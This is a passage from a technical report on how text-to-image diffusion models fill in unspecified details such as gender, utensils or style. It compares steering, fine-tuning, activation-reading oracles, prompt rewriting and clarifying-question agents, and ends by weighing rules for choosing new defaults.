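The probes were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and most accurate near the middle of the network. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the starting noise contains scattered cues, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, and that self-attention makes them consistent.

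The structure of the layers also helps explain the difference. In cross-attention, the keys and values depend only on the prompt, so the outputs for two pictures with the same prompt can differ only in how much weight each position gives to each word. In self-attention, the values come from the picture itself, so the outputs can differ far more.

A probe that compares pictures made from the same prompt can detect only what differs between them, which limits what it can reveal about the cause of a default. If the word "CEO" shifts every picture equally far towards showing a man, the probe cannot detect that effect, however strong it is.

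The image side of cross-attention contains information about features the prompt doesn't mention. *BiasMap* (2025) uses this information by computing the key for a word missing from the prompt and comparing it with the queries of the image positions. This gives a map of where the forming image matches that word.

Probes also need examples of both outcomes, so they are hardest to apply to the strongest defaults. If a model draws round cookies 98% of the time, only about 60 of 3,000 pictures would show another shape. Stable Diffusion drew so few old people that Zaleska and colleagues had to add prompts such as "a person with gray hair" to get enough examples.

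### Steering with the probes

The weights of a trained probe also define a direction in which to change the activations. ICM scales the weights to length 1 and adds a multiple of them to the layer's activations $H$:

$$H' = H + \alpha \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the picture towards a man and a negative one towards a woman. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers steered two to four self-attention layers, with an $\alpha$ of 8 to 15 in either direction. They started after the first 15 steps, because the probes were less accurate before that. Too large an $\alpha$ damages the picture.

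To balance the genders, the program picks a direction at random for each batch and steers every picture in the batch that way. The random draw produces the even split, as long as the steering is strong enough. In FLUX.1 dev, steering ten layers towards women raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and steering towards men raised the share of men from 39% to 95%. With a fair draw, about 52% of the pictures would show women.

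The measure of success is the fairness discrepancy, the distance between the mix of labels in the pictures and an even mix. For two genders, if $p$ is the share of women, it is

$$\mathrm{FD} = \sqrt{(p - 0.5)^2 + (1 - p - 0.5)^2} = \sqrt{2}\,|p - 0.5|$$

A score of 0 means an even gender split, and 0.71 means everyone has the same gender. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.564, equivalent to a 90/10 split.

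Zaleska and colleagues then compared self-attention with cross-attention in the same blocks of the network. They also fine-tuned the model by training LoRA adapters on one kind of layer or the other. Lower scores are better.

| Change to the model | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
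| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

For gender, steering after self-attention gave the equivalent of a 56 to 44 split, compared with 76 to 24 after cross-attention. Steering after self-attention also worked better for age and race. Image quality was similar for gender and age, but for race, FID was worse with self-attention (129.5 against 120.3).

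Fine-tuning cross-attention worked better than fine-tuning self-attention for age and race, and fine-tuning self-attention made the age balance slightly worse than in the original model. The advantage of self-attention therefore applies to this kind of steering, not to every way of changing the layers. The fine-tuning data may explain the reversal. The researchers generated pictures from prompts such as "a face of a young doctor" and trained the model to produce them from "a face of a doctor". This changes what the model draws for a word, and words affect the image through cross-attention.

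### The "USA president" experiment

The prompt "a photo of the USA president" usually makes SDXL draw Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Zaleska and colleagues trained probes to separate Obama from the others and chose the best 20 of the model's 70 self-attention layers. They then steered 100 pictures towards Obama. The similarity in the table is the CLIP score between each steered picture and its original, where a higher score means a smaller change.

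| Layers steered | Pictures steered to Obama | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Best 20 | 83% | 0.893 |
| Random 20 | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The choice of layers matters, since the gap between 83% and 51% is too large to be chance in a sample of 100. Steering every layer worked slightly more often but badly degraded the pictures. The 51% for random layers is harder to interpret, because some of the pictures may already have shown Obama without steering.

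This default differs from most others in this report because the prompt implies a real office with one current holder. A user who wants a current picture needs the right person rather than an even mixture of people. Steering can produce any face the model knows, but someone has to update the target after each change of president.

### How ICM compares with DIFFLENS

Zaleska and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that ICM balances pictures better than the best existing methods. The main competing method is DIFFLENS, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested on the same four occupations in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The table also includes Latent Direction, an earlier steering method. Lower values are better in every column.

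| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID, gender | FID, age | FID, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFFLENS | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.8 | 99.2 | 119.9 |
| ICM | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 122.1 | 114.9 | 116.9 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129.4 | 113.8 | 128.3 |

DIFFLENS had the lowest discrepancy and the best picture quality for gender and age, while Latent Direction had the lowest discrepancy for race. ICM did not have the lowest discrepancy for any of the three, but all its scores were lower than DIFFLENS's 0.401 for race and Latent Direction's 0.305 for gender. Its images also matched the prompts slightly better than DIFFLENS's.

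The difference for gender is small, and less convincing than the difference for age. With 500 pictures per prompt, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.025 by chance. A score of 0.046 means the share of women is about three percentage points from 50%, and 0.087 means it is about six points away.

DIFFLENS steers a single place, the bottleneck in the middle of the network. A single number there often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it directly can have side effects. Shi and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $s$ in which only a few numbers differ from zero:

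$$s = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of the original list. Each number in $s$, called a feature, is meant to represent one thing. A separate classifier estimates the probability of each gender from the features. The researchers select the features that most affect that probability, increase or decrease them during generation, and convert the result back. The diffusion network stays fixed, but both added parts need training.

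Several of the gender features that Shi and colleagues found were recognisable, such as short hair, a moustache and a side pose. In a test on a model that generates only faces, selecting and changing the original activations directly gave a discrepancy of 0.072 and an FID of 41.7. Using the autoencoder reduced these to 0.002 and 31.9. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not precisely identify some race-related features and that strong edits reduced image quality.

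### Do prompted and unprompted choices work differently?

Zaleska and colleagues argue that a model uses different internal mechanisms when it draws a man by default and when the prompt asks for one. To test this, they trained probes on the model's activations to tell the two cases apart, a task where guessing would be right half the time. One set of activations came from the prompt "a photo of a person" when the picture happened to show a man, and the other came from "a photo of a man".

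| Explicit prompt | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| "a photo of a younger person" | 88.9% |
| "a photo of a dark hair person" | 88.6% |
| "a photo of a light hair person" | 80.4% |
| "a photo of a happy person" | 79.3% |
| "a photo of a woman" | 70.5% |
| "a photo of an older person" | 68.6% |
| "a photo of a man" | 62.1% |
| "a photo of a sad person" | 56.8% |

For "sad" and "man", the probes did little better than guessing. The higher scores show that the activations differ, but some difference is unavoidable because the two prompts contain different words. The scores therefore don't show that the network produces the result in a different way.

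A second experiment suggests considerable overlap. The researchers steered gender with two sets of probes, one trained on open prompts and the other on explicit prompts, which named the gender. The discrepancy was nearly the same, at 0.089 for the open-prompt probes and 0.087 for the explicit-prompt probes. The open-prompt probes changed the pictures less, with a similarity to the originals of 0.883 compared with 0.850. The paper's headline result for gender exactly matches the explicit-prompt figures, so it seems to have come from those probes.

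### Why cross-attention works too

The previous section described TIME and UCE, which change defaults by editing the cross-attention matrices. It is also possible to steer the output of cross-attention, as Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, demonstrated. For gender, their method works like this:

1. Before any generation, it compares prompts that do and don't name a gender, and calculates a "male" and a "female" direction for every cross-attention layer and step.
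2. At the first denoising step of a new picture, it measures how strongly the cross-attention output points in either direction. If the signal is strong, the prompt has probably named a gender, and the method leaves the picture alone.
3. Otherwise, it picks a gender at random.
4. At every layer and step, it removes whatever part of the output lies along the two directions, then adds the chosen direction at the strength that is typical of prompts naming that gender.

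The average distance from an even split across eight professions fell from 0.403 to 0.051 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.381 to 0.075 in SDXL, and from 0.473 to 0.097 in SANA, a transformer model with separate cross-attention layers. With the check in step 2, prompts for a male professional produced men in 99.5% of pictures, compared with only about 73% without it.

Multiplying these distances by $\sqrt{2}$ converts them to fairness discrepancies. Stable Diffusion 1.5's discrepancy fell from 0.57 to 0.07, close to the drop from 0.564 to 0.085 that Zaleska and colleagues measured for self-attention. We can't tell from these figures which method is better, because the two teams used different professions and classifiers, but the results show that cross-attention is not always a poor place to steer. Zaleska and colleagues changed cross-attention only in a few blocks and only after the 15th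 step, whereas Gaintseva and colleagues changed every layer from the first step and removed the existing signal before adding a new one.

UCE barely changed the gap in the *EquiSteer* test, leaving it at 0.400, although it had greatly reduced gender bias in its developers' own tests. The edited model's images also matched ordinary captions far less well than the original model's, with a CLIP score of 18.1 instead of 26.4. This suggests that the edit damaged the model, perhaps because of unsuitable settings, so the result may not be a fair measure of UCE.

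### Words shift the odds, noise settles the picture

A simple model shows how both kinds of attention can matter. Suppose the starting noise gives each forming picture a score, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the picture shows a woman if the score is above a threshold set by the prompt. Before editing, 4% of the pictures for "A photo of a CEO" showed women, which corresponds to a threshold of 1.75. TIME raised the share to 35.2%, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 0.38. Steering could achieve the same result by adding 1.37 to each score without changing the threshold.

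In this model, the words determine the threshold and self-attention develops the score from the noise. A probe trained on pictures of CEOs can find the score, which varies from picture to picture, but not the threshold, which is the same for all of them. So probes can be accurate after self-attention, and edits to cross-attention can still work. The real process is less tidy because the two kinds of layer alternate and affect each other at every step.

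Independent evidence suggests that the starting noise can determine how an individual image turns out. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes research that found some prompts succeed only from particular kinds of starting noise. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the noise strongly influences colours and poses, whatever the prompt means.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers adjusted the noise to try to make the prompt "photo of a doctor" produce a person of a chosen gender and race. This often failed when they used that prompt from the start. They had more success when they first adjusted the noise for 200 rounds with a prompt that named the gender, such as "photo of a female doctor". Noise can therefore produce a result that the prompt makes unlikely, but such noise seems hard to find.

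Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 process text and image in shared attention layers, which makes the two harder to separate. *FairFlow* (2026) reports that bias in the text and image parts of these models reinforces itself as information passes between them. Dahary and colleagues, cited by Yamamoto and colleagues, found that the text tokens in such models contain a lot of information about the final image even at early steps. A choice could therefore begin in the noise and soon affect the activations that represent the words.

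### When a choice becomes hard to change

Steering has to happen before the picture settles. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) measured how late in generation different features can still be changed. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched partway through to "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then checked whether the finished picture showed an old person. They repeated this with the switch at different steps, for about 800 combinations of feature and scene in five models.

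Style, season, weather and time of day became fixed early, and gender and age around the middle. Accessories could still be changed later than any of these. In SDXL, adding an accessory still worked in half of attempts with about 41% of the generation process left. Features generally became fixed earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 dev than in the older models.

Unusual combinations required an earlier switch. A horse in a living room had to enter the prompt sooner than a cat, and a male cashier or a female football player also needed an earlier switch. This suggests that the further the wanted result is from the model's usual one, the earlier a method has to act. Steering that starts after step 15 preserves the picture's structure but may be too late to change a strong default.

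Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Strike a POSE*, 2026) studied defaults that remain after the prompt specifies gender. They compared pictures of "a man" and "a woman" in 20 occupations, generated from the same seeds. The men were more often doing the job, while the women were more often posing or standing idle. The difference in layout between the men's and women's pictures reached about 80% of its final size within the first 10% to 20% of the generation steps.

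They then used the prompt for one gender in the early steps and switched to the prompt for the other. In three of the four models tested, the requested gender appeared in only 50% to 81% of pictures. To avoid this, their method averages the model's predictions for the man and the woman during the early steps, then uses only the requested prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average guides the first 10 of 28 steps.

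This removed 58% to 72% of the occupation-specific differences in pose, activity and held objects, and at least 95% of pictures still showed the requested gender. It increased computation by about a fifth. Differences in clothing and expression, which form later, shrank by only 13% to 28%. Women still looked younger than men, but that gap narrowed by 29% to 40%.

Timing is a serious obstacle to using a method like ICM on the incomplete objects discussed earlier. Whether a car fits in the frame depends on the layout, so the boundary penalty acts in the first five steps. ICM's averaging also discards the positions that a probe would need to detect a car running off the edge. Chopsticks beside a bowl may be easier to change if, like accessories, they are not settled until later steps.

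### A language model that reads the activations

A linear probe predicts only one thing, such as whether the person will be a man or a woman. The language model that Yamamoto and colleagues trained, which they call an activation oracle, can take any question in ordinary English. It is based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and reads activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

To build the oracle, the researchers generated 500,000 pictures, each from a different prompt, and saved the activations at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Another language model wrote questions and answers about each picture, two about details stated in the prompt and three about details the prompt left open. Filtering left about 2.5 million question-answer pairs. A small network condenses the activations of 1,024 image patches into 64 tokens, which Llama receives together with the question. The researchers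 trained this network, along with LoRA adapters on Llama, to give the right answers. They trained a separate oracle for each of the three steps.

They tested the oracles on 1,000 new prompts. For comparison, a vision model of similar size answered the same questions from a preview decoded at the same step. The table gives the accuracy at step 6.

| Source of the answer | Details stated in the prompt | Details left open |
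|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle with activations from another picture | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision model with the preview | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

Guessing from the question alone was right for more than a third of the details left open. The preview raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the activations raised it by about 31. So at step 6, the activations contain much that the vision model can't yet find in the blurred preview.

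Some of this advantage may come from the oracle's training on 500,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. It could have recognised the prompt in the activations and answered with what the model usually draws for it. The oracle beat a language model that saw the prompt and a vision model that saw both the prompt and the preview, but those models had apparently not learned what Stable Diffusion 3.5 usually draws. A fairer comparison would train a language model on the same questions, with the prompts in place of the activations. Recognising the prompt can't fully explain the oracle's accuracy, though, because accuracy rose at later steps while the prompts stayed the same.

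As described earlier, answers about layout improved little after step 6, but those about colour and texture improved a lot. Answers about material and colour improved most sharply between steps 6 and 13, and those about the number of objects between steps 13 and 21. Sammani and colleagues also found that broad properties of a scene settle early, but in their results colours tended to settle early too.

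Answers to questions about whether an object is present also improved little after step 6, but this doesn't show that a reader could predict early on whether chopsticks will appear. The researchers told the question writer to avoid asking about absent objects, except once in 3% of the pictures. The correct answer must therefore usually have been "yes", and an oracle that had learned this could do well without detecting anything.

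More important for defaults, the question writer was also told to leave out anything with an obvious answer, such as the colour of the sky or of a lab coat. A language model then tried to answer each question without seeing the prompt or the picture, and the researchers discarded any question it answered correctly with high confidence. This removed 12,623 questions about details left open, and would probably have removed "What colour are the roses?"

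The filter makes sense for testing whether the oracle reads the activations, since it could guess that the roses will be red without reading them. But the test then covers choices that vary between pictures and largely excludes the strongest assumptions. Each answer also describes only one picture, so one answer can't establish a default.

### Steering with the oracle and with Concept Sliders

The oracle can also help change a picture. Yamamoto and colleagues write a question with a wanted and an unwanted answer, such as "What medium is the image made in?" with "Pencil" and "Photography". They then train a LoRA adapter on the image model so that the oracle assigns a higher probability to the wanted answer at step 6. A second part of the training objective keeps the oracle's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to what they were before. Training one adapter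 takes 50 prompts and about 18 minutes.

They compared this with Concept Sliders, a widely used way to control a feature by degrees. A slider is also a LoRA adapter, but it learns from the image model's own predictions. If $v(c)$ is the prediction for a prompt $c$, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the same prompt with "as a pencil sketch" or "as a photograph" added, the adapter learns to turn $v(c)$ into

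$$v(c) + \eta\,\big(v(c^+) - v(c^-)\big)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the change during training. Afterwards, the user can strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling the adapter. *FreeSliders* (2025), which proposes a training-free version, explains that the adapter can also start partway through generation, leaving the early steps unchanged.

When a feature is hard to put into words, a slider can learn it from pairs of pictures. *Concept Sliders* (2023) describes training the adapter to produce one picture of each pair in the negative direction and the other in the positive direction. In principle, pairs of cropped and complete cars could train a slider for completeness without relying on the word "complete", which has little effect.

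The comparison covered eight features: four artistic styles, sepia tones, a minimal composition, golden-hour light and rain. A stronger adapter produces the feature more often but changes more of the picture, so the researchers set limits on the average change, measured by a perceptual distance called DreamSim. At each limit, they used the strength that produced the feature most often. A third method trained the adapter using the vision model and decoded previews instead of the oracle.

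| Limit on change | Vision model | Concept Sliders | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.4% | 16.8% | 40.6% |
| 0.4 | 27.3% | 56.6% | 67.6% |
| 0.5 | 31.2% | 75.8% | 81.2% |

The oracle's lead over Concept Sliders was large at the tightest limit and small at the loosest. Part of the large gap may come from the strengths tested. The researchers tried six for the oracle, starting at half the strength used in training, but only four for the sliders, starting at full strength. If full strength already changed the pictures too much, a weaker slider might have met the tightest limit and still produced the feature in some of them. For watercolour, the sliders' success rate rose from 19% at the tightest limit to 100% at the next.

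The researchers also tested each feature on only 32 prompts, and they chose the strengths on the same prompts they used to report success. None of the eight features is an added object, such as a fork, or a missing part, such as the rear of a car. A method that can turn a photograph into a sketch may not be able to remove chopsticks.

### Which parts of the network matter in a newer model

Yamamoto and colleagues used the oracle to estimate how much each of 1,375 components of Stable Diffusion 3.5 contributes to a feature. They made pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether a door was red or blue, and scored each component by its effect on the oracle's answer. Then they regenerated the first picture, replacing the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from the second.

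Swapping four components changed the feature in 56% of cases, and swapping 32 changed it in 86%. With random components, the rates were 8% and 13%. The highest-scoring components for all the features included early-block MLPs, which are small networks that process each position separately. A comparison limited to self-attention and cross-attention would miss them. The text tokens also contributed less at later steps, as one would expect if the words act mainly at the start.

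These prompts named the feature, so the results concern requested details and may not apply fully to defaults. The results also come from a single image model, because training one oracle took 8.5 to 9 days on one graphics processor. An oracle trained for one step becomes much less accurate when it is applied to activations from a distant step, so covering the whole process requires several oracles.

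Language models wrote the questions and judged the answers, and no person checked the judgements. Two different judges agreed on more than 90% of the oracle's answers at step 6, but they could make the same mistakes. Counting the oracle's answers at step 6 over many seeds could in principle reveal defaults without running the other 22 steps. But a third of the answers are wrong, so it would be more reliable to finish the pictures and count what they show.

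## Changing the prompt, and choosing the new default

Users of the leading commercial systems can't edit the weights or access the activations, so they can only change the text the image model receives. A user can state the missing detail, a language model can fill it in automatically, or a program can ask the user about it.

### Stating the detail

The simplest way to get blue roses is to type "blue roses". OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends naming materials, lighting and colours, listing unwanted things such as logos, and describing the framing with phrases like "full body visible, feet included". That last phrase is meant to prevent the cut-off figures discussed earlier, though OpenAI gives no success rates.

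The guide also shows what the model adds when a prompt leaves details open. The prompt is for a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship, and it doesn't describe the trophy or uniforms or request any lettering. OpenAI generated one picture at each of three settings for how much the model plans before drawing. The trophy had a crown at the lowest setting and a laurel wreath at the middle one. All three pictures contained the word "CHAMPIONS", though more planning moved the sign into the stands.

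To leave something out, some systems accept a negative prompt, a separate list of unwanted things. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a box for this in the tools for Imagen, one of Google's families of image models. In open diffusion models, the negative prompt $c^-$ usually replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(c^-) + w\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(c^-)\big)$$

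Here $c$ is the ordinary prompt and $w > 1$ is the guidance strength. If $c$ is "a bowl of noodles" and $c^-$ is "chopsticks", each step moves the picture towards noodles and away from chopsticks, so the model doesn't have to interpret the word "without". Google doesn't say whether Imagen works this way.

Stating a detail works only if the user notices that it is missing and the model can draw it on request. Models often fail to draw a requested clock time or a closed refrigerator.

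### Looking up the details: Culture-TRIP

Sometimes the user doesn't know which details to state. Someone who wants a picture of a hangari, a traditional Korean jar, may know the word but not the jar's usual shape or colour. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Culture-TRIP*, automated the research. Their program works as follows:

1. It looks up the noun on Wikipedia, and searches the web if Wikipedia has too little.
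2. A language model, LLaMA-3-70B, combines the facts with the user's prompt.
3. The same model scores the new prompt from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, historical background, purpose, visual details such as colour and shape, and comparison with a well-known object.
4. If the total is above 40 out of 50, the program stops and sends the prompt to the image model.
5. Otherwise, the language model explains the low scores and suggests improvements, and the program returns to step 2. It stops after five rounds at the latest.

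The researchers chose 25 nouns from each of eight countries and put each into 50 sentence templates, which gave 10,000 prompts. Stable Diffusion 2 generated pictures from four versions of each prompt. Sixty-six people who came from the relevant country, or had at least three years' experience of its culture, then ranked the four pictures from 1 (best) to 4. The table gives the average ranks, which would be 2.5 if the ranking were random.

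| Question | Original prompt | With raw facts | Refined for clarity, background and purpose | Refined on all five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the culture | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.56 | 2.18 |
| Shows the noun naturally | 2.76 | 2.69 | 2.38 | 2.18 |
| Is inoffensive | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.46 | 2.13 |
| Matches the description | 2.53 | 2.66 | 2.51 | 2.30 |

The full method beat the original prompt in 61% of direct comparisons, a modest improvement on an even 50%. Most of the gain in cultural representation came from the two visual criteria. This makes sense because an image model can draw a colour or a shape but can do little with the date when people first used a jar. Pasting the raw facts into the prompt made pictures match their descriptions slightly less well, probably because many of the facts were irrelevant to the picture.

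The average improvement was 11% higher for the rarer half of the nouns, based on how often Jeong and colleagues found each one in captions from a filtered version of the model's training data. Stable Diffusion already drew pho, the Vietnamese noodle soup, well without help. The study tested a model from 2022, and some countries had as few as five raters, so the results are better evidence about the method than about how much current models need it.

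The program never checks the generated pictures. It stops when its text passes the language model's own evaluation, and this text can contain new assumptions. For example, the program rewards comparisons with well-known objects, but if the rewriter compares Somali canjeero to injera, the image model may draw injera. The historical background could also make modern scenes look old-fashioned. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia and the web are culturally biased, but they did not test whether the longer prompts made pictures of the same noun more alike.

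### What commercial rewriters add

Several companies routinely rewrite prompts. According to *Image generation*, OpenAI's guide to the image tool in its chat models, the chat model automatically revises the prompt before the image model receives it. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt gives the scarf to the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is "warm, heartwarming".

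Google turns on its prompt rewriter by default for Imagen 3 and 4, and warns that without it pictures may be worse and match the prompt less well. Its example prompt describes a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh. Google prints two rewrites of this prompt, and both give the raccoon a white shirt and a bow tie and make the background blue, yellow and green. Two rewrites are a tiny sample, but they illustrate how a rewriter can add defaults such as the bow tie to the prompt before the image model runs.

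Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes how its version of DALL-E 3, retired in March 2026, rewrote users' prompts for safety and to produce "more diverse and higher-quality images". The rewriting turned a request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline into a long description with a sunset, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. These details are much like the national emblems that image models add to pictures of a country.

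A rewriter's instructions can encourage additions. In *CRAFT* (2025), a research system that revises a prompt after a picture fails a check, the instructions allow the language model to be creative by "adding new elements".

Rewriting could also make pictures more varied, if the language model chose different details each time. But it can't find out what a particular user wants. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) compared rewriting with asking questions on 29 professional design tasks, with a language model playing the user. The average similarity to the target picture was 0.471 for the original prompt and 0.513 after automatic rewriting. It was 0.596 when a language model chose which questions to ask, and 0.613 when a formula chose them. Scores varied a lot between tasks, but asking questions seems to have improved similarity much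 more than using the formula to choose them.

### Asking the user

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built at Google DeepMind that ask the user questions before generating an image. A language model, Gemini 1.5, converts the prompt into a "belief graph", which lists things that may appear in the picture, along with their attributes and relations, and gives each a probability and an importance score. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 35% chance that a fork appears and a 9% chance that the food is American. Users can correct the graph directly or answer questions about it.

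One of their agents multiplies each item's importance by its entropy and asks about the item with the highest product. A fork with a probability of 35% has an entropy of 0.93 bits. If the language model assigned a 98% probability to a cookie being round, the entropy for its shape would be only 0.14 bits. The agent is therefore least likely to ask about the strongest assumptions. Wen and colleagues' formula has the same weakness because it also multiplies importance by entropy.

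The probabilities come from the language model, and Hahn and colleagues point out that they don't describe what the image model draws. If Gemini gives a very high probability to a Thai curry coming with a spoon and fork, the agent doesn't ask the user about cutlery, even if the image model usually adds chopsticks.

Another agent chooses questions without the graph. It gives the language model the conversation so far and a few principles, such as avoiding repetition and keeping questions easy to answer. This agent did best on most measures. In the automatic tests, a second language model played a user with a target picture in mind and answered 15 questions. On 30 artistic scenes, the score for how well the picture matched the full description rose from 0.35 to 0.96. A large rise was almost inevitable, because the agent had collected 15 answers while the comparison used only the short original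 prompt.

People also ranked four pictures, three from agents and one from the original prompt, by how close they were to the target. Hahn and colleagues report that an agent's picture came first in more than 80% of cases, but random choices would have given 75%. Comparing the agent without the graph directly with the original prompt is more informative. The table gives the share of cases in which each came first.

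| Source of the target pictures | Style: no questions | Style: agent | Content: no questions | Content: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 10% | 51% | 18% | 30% |
| ImageInWords, a set of detailed descriptions | 16% | 37% | 22% | 24% |
| Artistic scenes | 3% | 64% | 13% | 37% |

The agent was clearly better at style. Its advantage in content was smaller, and almost disappeared for ImageInWords.

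Wen and colleagues ask users questions with pictures instead of words. For an app icon about hiking, the user chooses among a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. The program draws all the options from the same seed and changes only the feature in question. In a test with 128 people, those who answered such questions gave the system 21.8 out of 28 for how well it realised their idea, while those who wrote and revised their own prompts gave it 18.2. The two groups reported similar workloads. Participants found about 53% of the questions useful.

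Participants chose "Other" in fewer than 5% of answers. The options may have been good, or people may have accepted them because writing an answer took more effort. One participant started with a 21-word description of a bedroom and ended with a 160-word description that included pastel murals and pop art. Wen and colleagues see this as people discovering what they like. But a language model proposed the options, so its assumptions may have shaped what they discovered.

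The latest of these studies, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model to ask better questions. A program took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and turned the rest into an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew all the details, then wrote a full prompt. Its reward was the share of hidden details that the prompt contained.

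With one question per hidden detail, the assistant recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after it. When it guessed without asking anything, it recovered 15% before training and 14% after, so the training had improved its questions rather than its guesses. The low scores for guessing also show a risk of automatic rewriting, since a plausible detail is usually not the one a particular person had in mind.

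The researchers then asked 76 people to reproduce photographs that they could look at throughout the task. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained one. The trained assistant's questions brought the pictures closer to the photographs by 0.016 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, almost twice the untrained assistant's 0.0085, but both gains are small. Unlike these participants, real users often have no exact picture in mind.

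An answer is useful only if the image model follows it. In Wen and colleagues' study, some people who wrote their own prompts complained that the model ignored their instructions. Hahn and colleagues suggest generating several pictures and discarding those that don't match the user's answers. If a model draws a requested detail a quarter of the time, the chance of at least one success in four pictures is $1 - 0.75^4$, or 68%. Generating more pictures doesn't help if the model can never draw the detail.

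### Four ways to choose the new default

People stopped after about three questions, but a prompt leaves far more details of a picture unspecified. The model still has to fill in the rest, so anyone who removes an old default has to choose what replaces it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt is "a bowl of noodles" and that 60% of such bowls worldwide come with chopsticks, 20% with a fork and 20% with no utensil in view. In Osaka the shares are 80%, 0% and 20%, and in Turin they are 5%, 75% and 20%. The table shows how many of 100 pictures have chopsticks under each of four rules.

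| Rule | User in Osaka | User in Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Match the world's frequencies | 60 | 60 |
| Give each option equal weight | 33 | 33 |
| Follow the user's place and language | 80 | 5 |
| Leave the choice to the user | As the user decides | As the user decides |

The best argument for matching the world's frequencies is accuracy. Someone who sees many of these pictures gets a roughly correct idea of how people eat noodles, and the company doesn't have to decide which custom deserves more attention, though it still has to decide what to count. Counting bowls in restaurants gives a different result from counting bowls in photographs, and the result also changes if spaghetti counts as noodles. World Wide Dishes lists the usual utensils for a dish but not how often people use each one. Under this rule, most pictures of CEOs would show men for as long as most CEOs are men.

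Equal weight is most attractive where the real frequencies are unknown or result from unfair treatment. It is also easy to check, which is one reason researchers use an even split as the target for professions. TIME overshot that target for teachers and lawyers. For the noodles, the result of equal weighting depends entirely on the list of options. Adding "spoon" and "fingers" to the list lowers the share of chopsticks from 33% to 20% and means that people eat with their fingers in a fifth of the pictures, which few people anywhere would recognise as normal.

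Following the user's location and language gives most people what they expected without extra typing. It would also address the complaint from Kiden and colleagues' workshops that a "standard breakfast" was almost always bacon and eggs. But the user in Turin may be designing a menu for a ramen restaurant, and people in dozens of countries write prompts in English. Even knowing the right country may not be enough, since Thais, for example, often use chopsticks for noodle soup but not for rice dishes. This rule also requires the provider to use people's locations, and it would mostly show them their own customs.

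The argument for letting users choose is that only they know what the picture is for. Without asking a question, a system can show several different bowls and let the user pick one, as in Hutchinson and colleagues' "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". Google's interface for Imagen returns four pictures by default, while OpenAI returns one, according to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for its 2.5 models. Four pictures give the user a choice only if they differ in the relevant way, and four bowls with chopsticks don't. Someone still has to decide which options to show, and users who don't care will take whatever comes first.

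For the noodles, it seems best to show the usual utensil if the prompt names a dish that has one, such as pho or spaghetti, and otherwise to offer a few bowls with different common utensils. The user's location is weak evidence and should matter less than anything in the prompt. The case for an even split is stronger for professions than for noodles, because repeating the existing imbalance can harm people other than the user.

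### Gemini's images of people

All of these rules need an exception for prompts that already state or imply the detail in question. A picture of a noodle stall in eighteenth-century Japan shouldn't include forks, whatever the general rule for noodles. Google's experience in February 2024 shows what can happen without such an exception.

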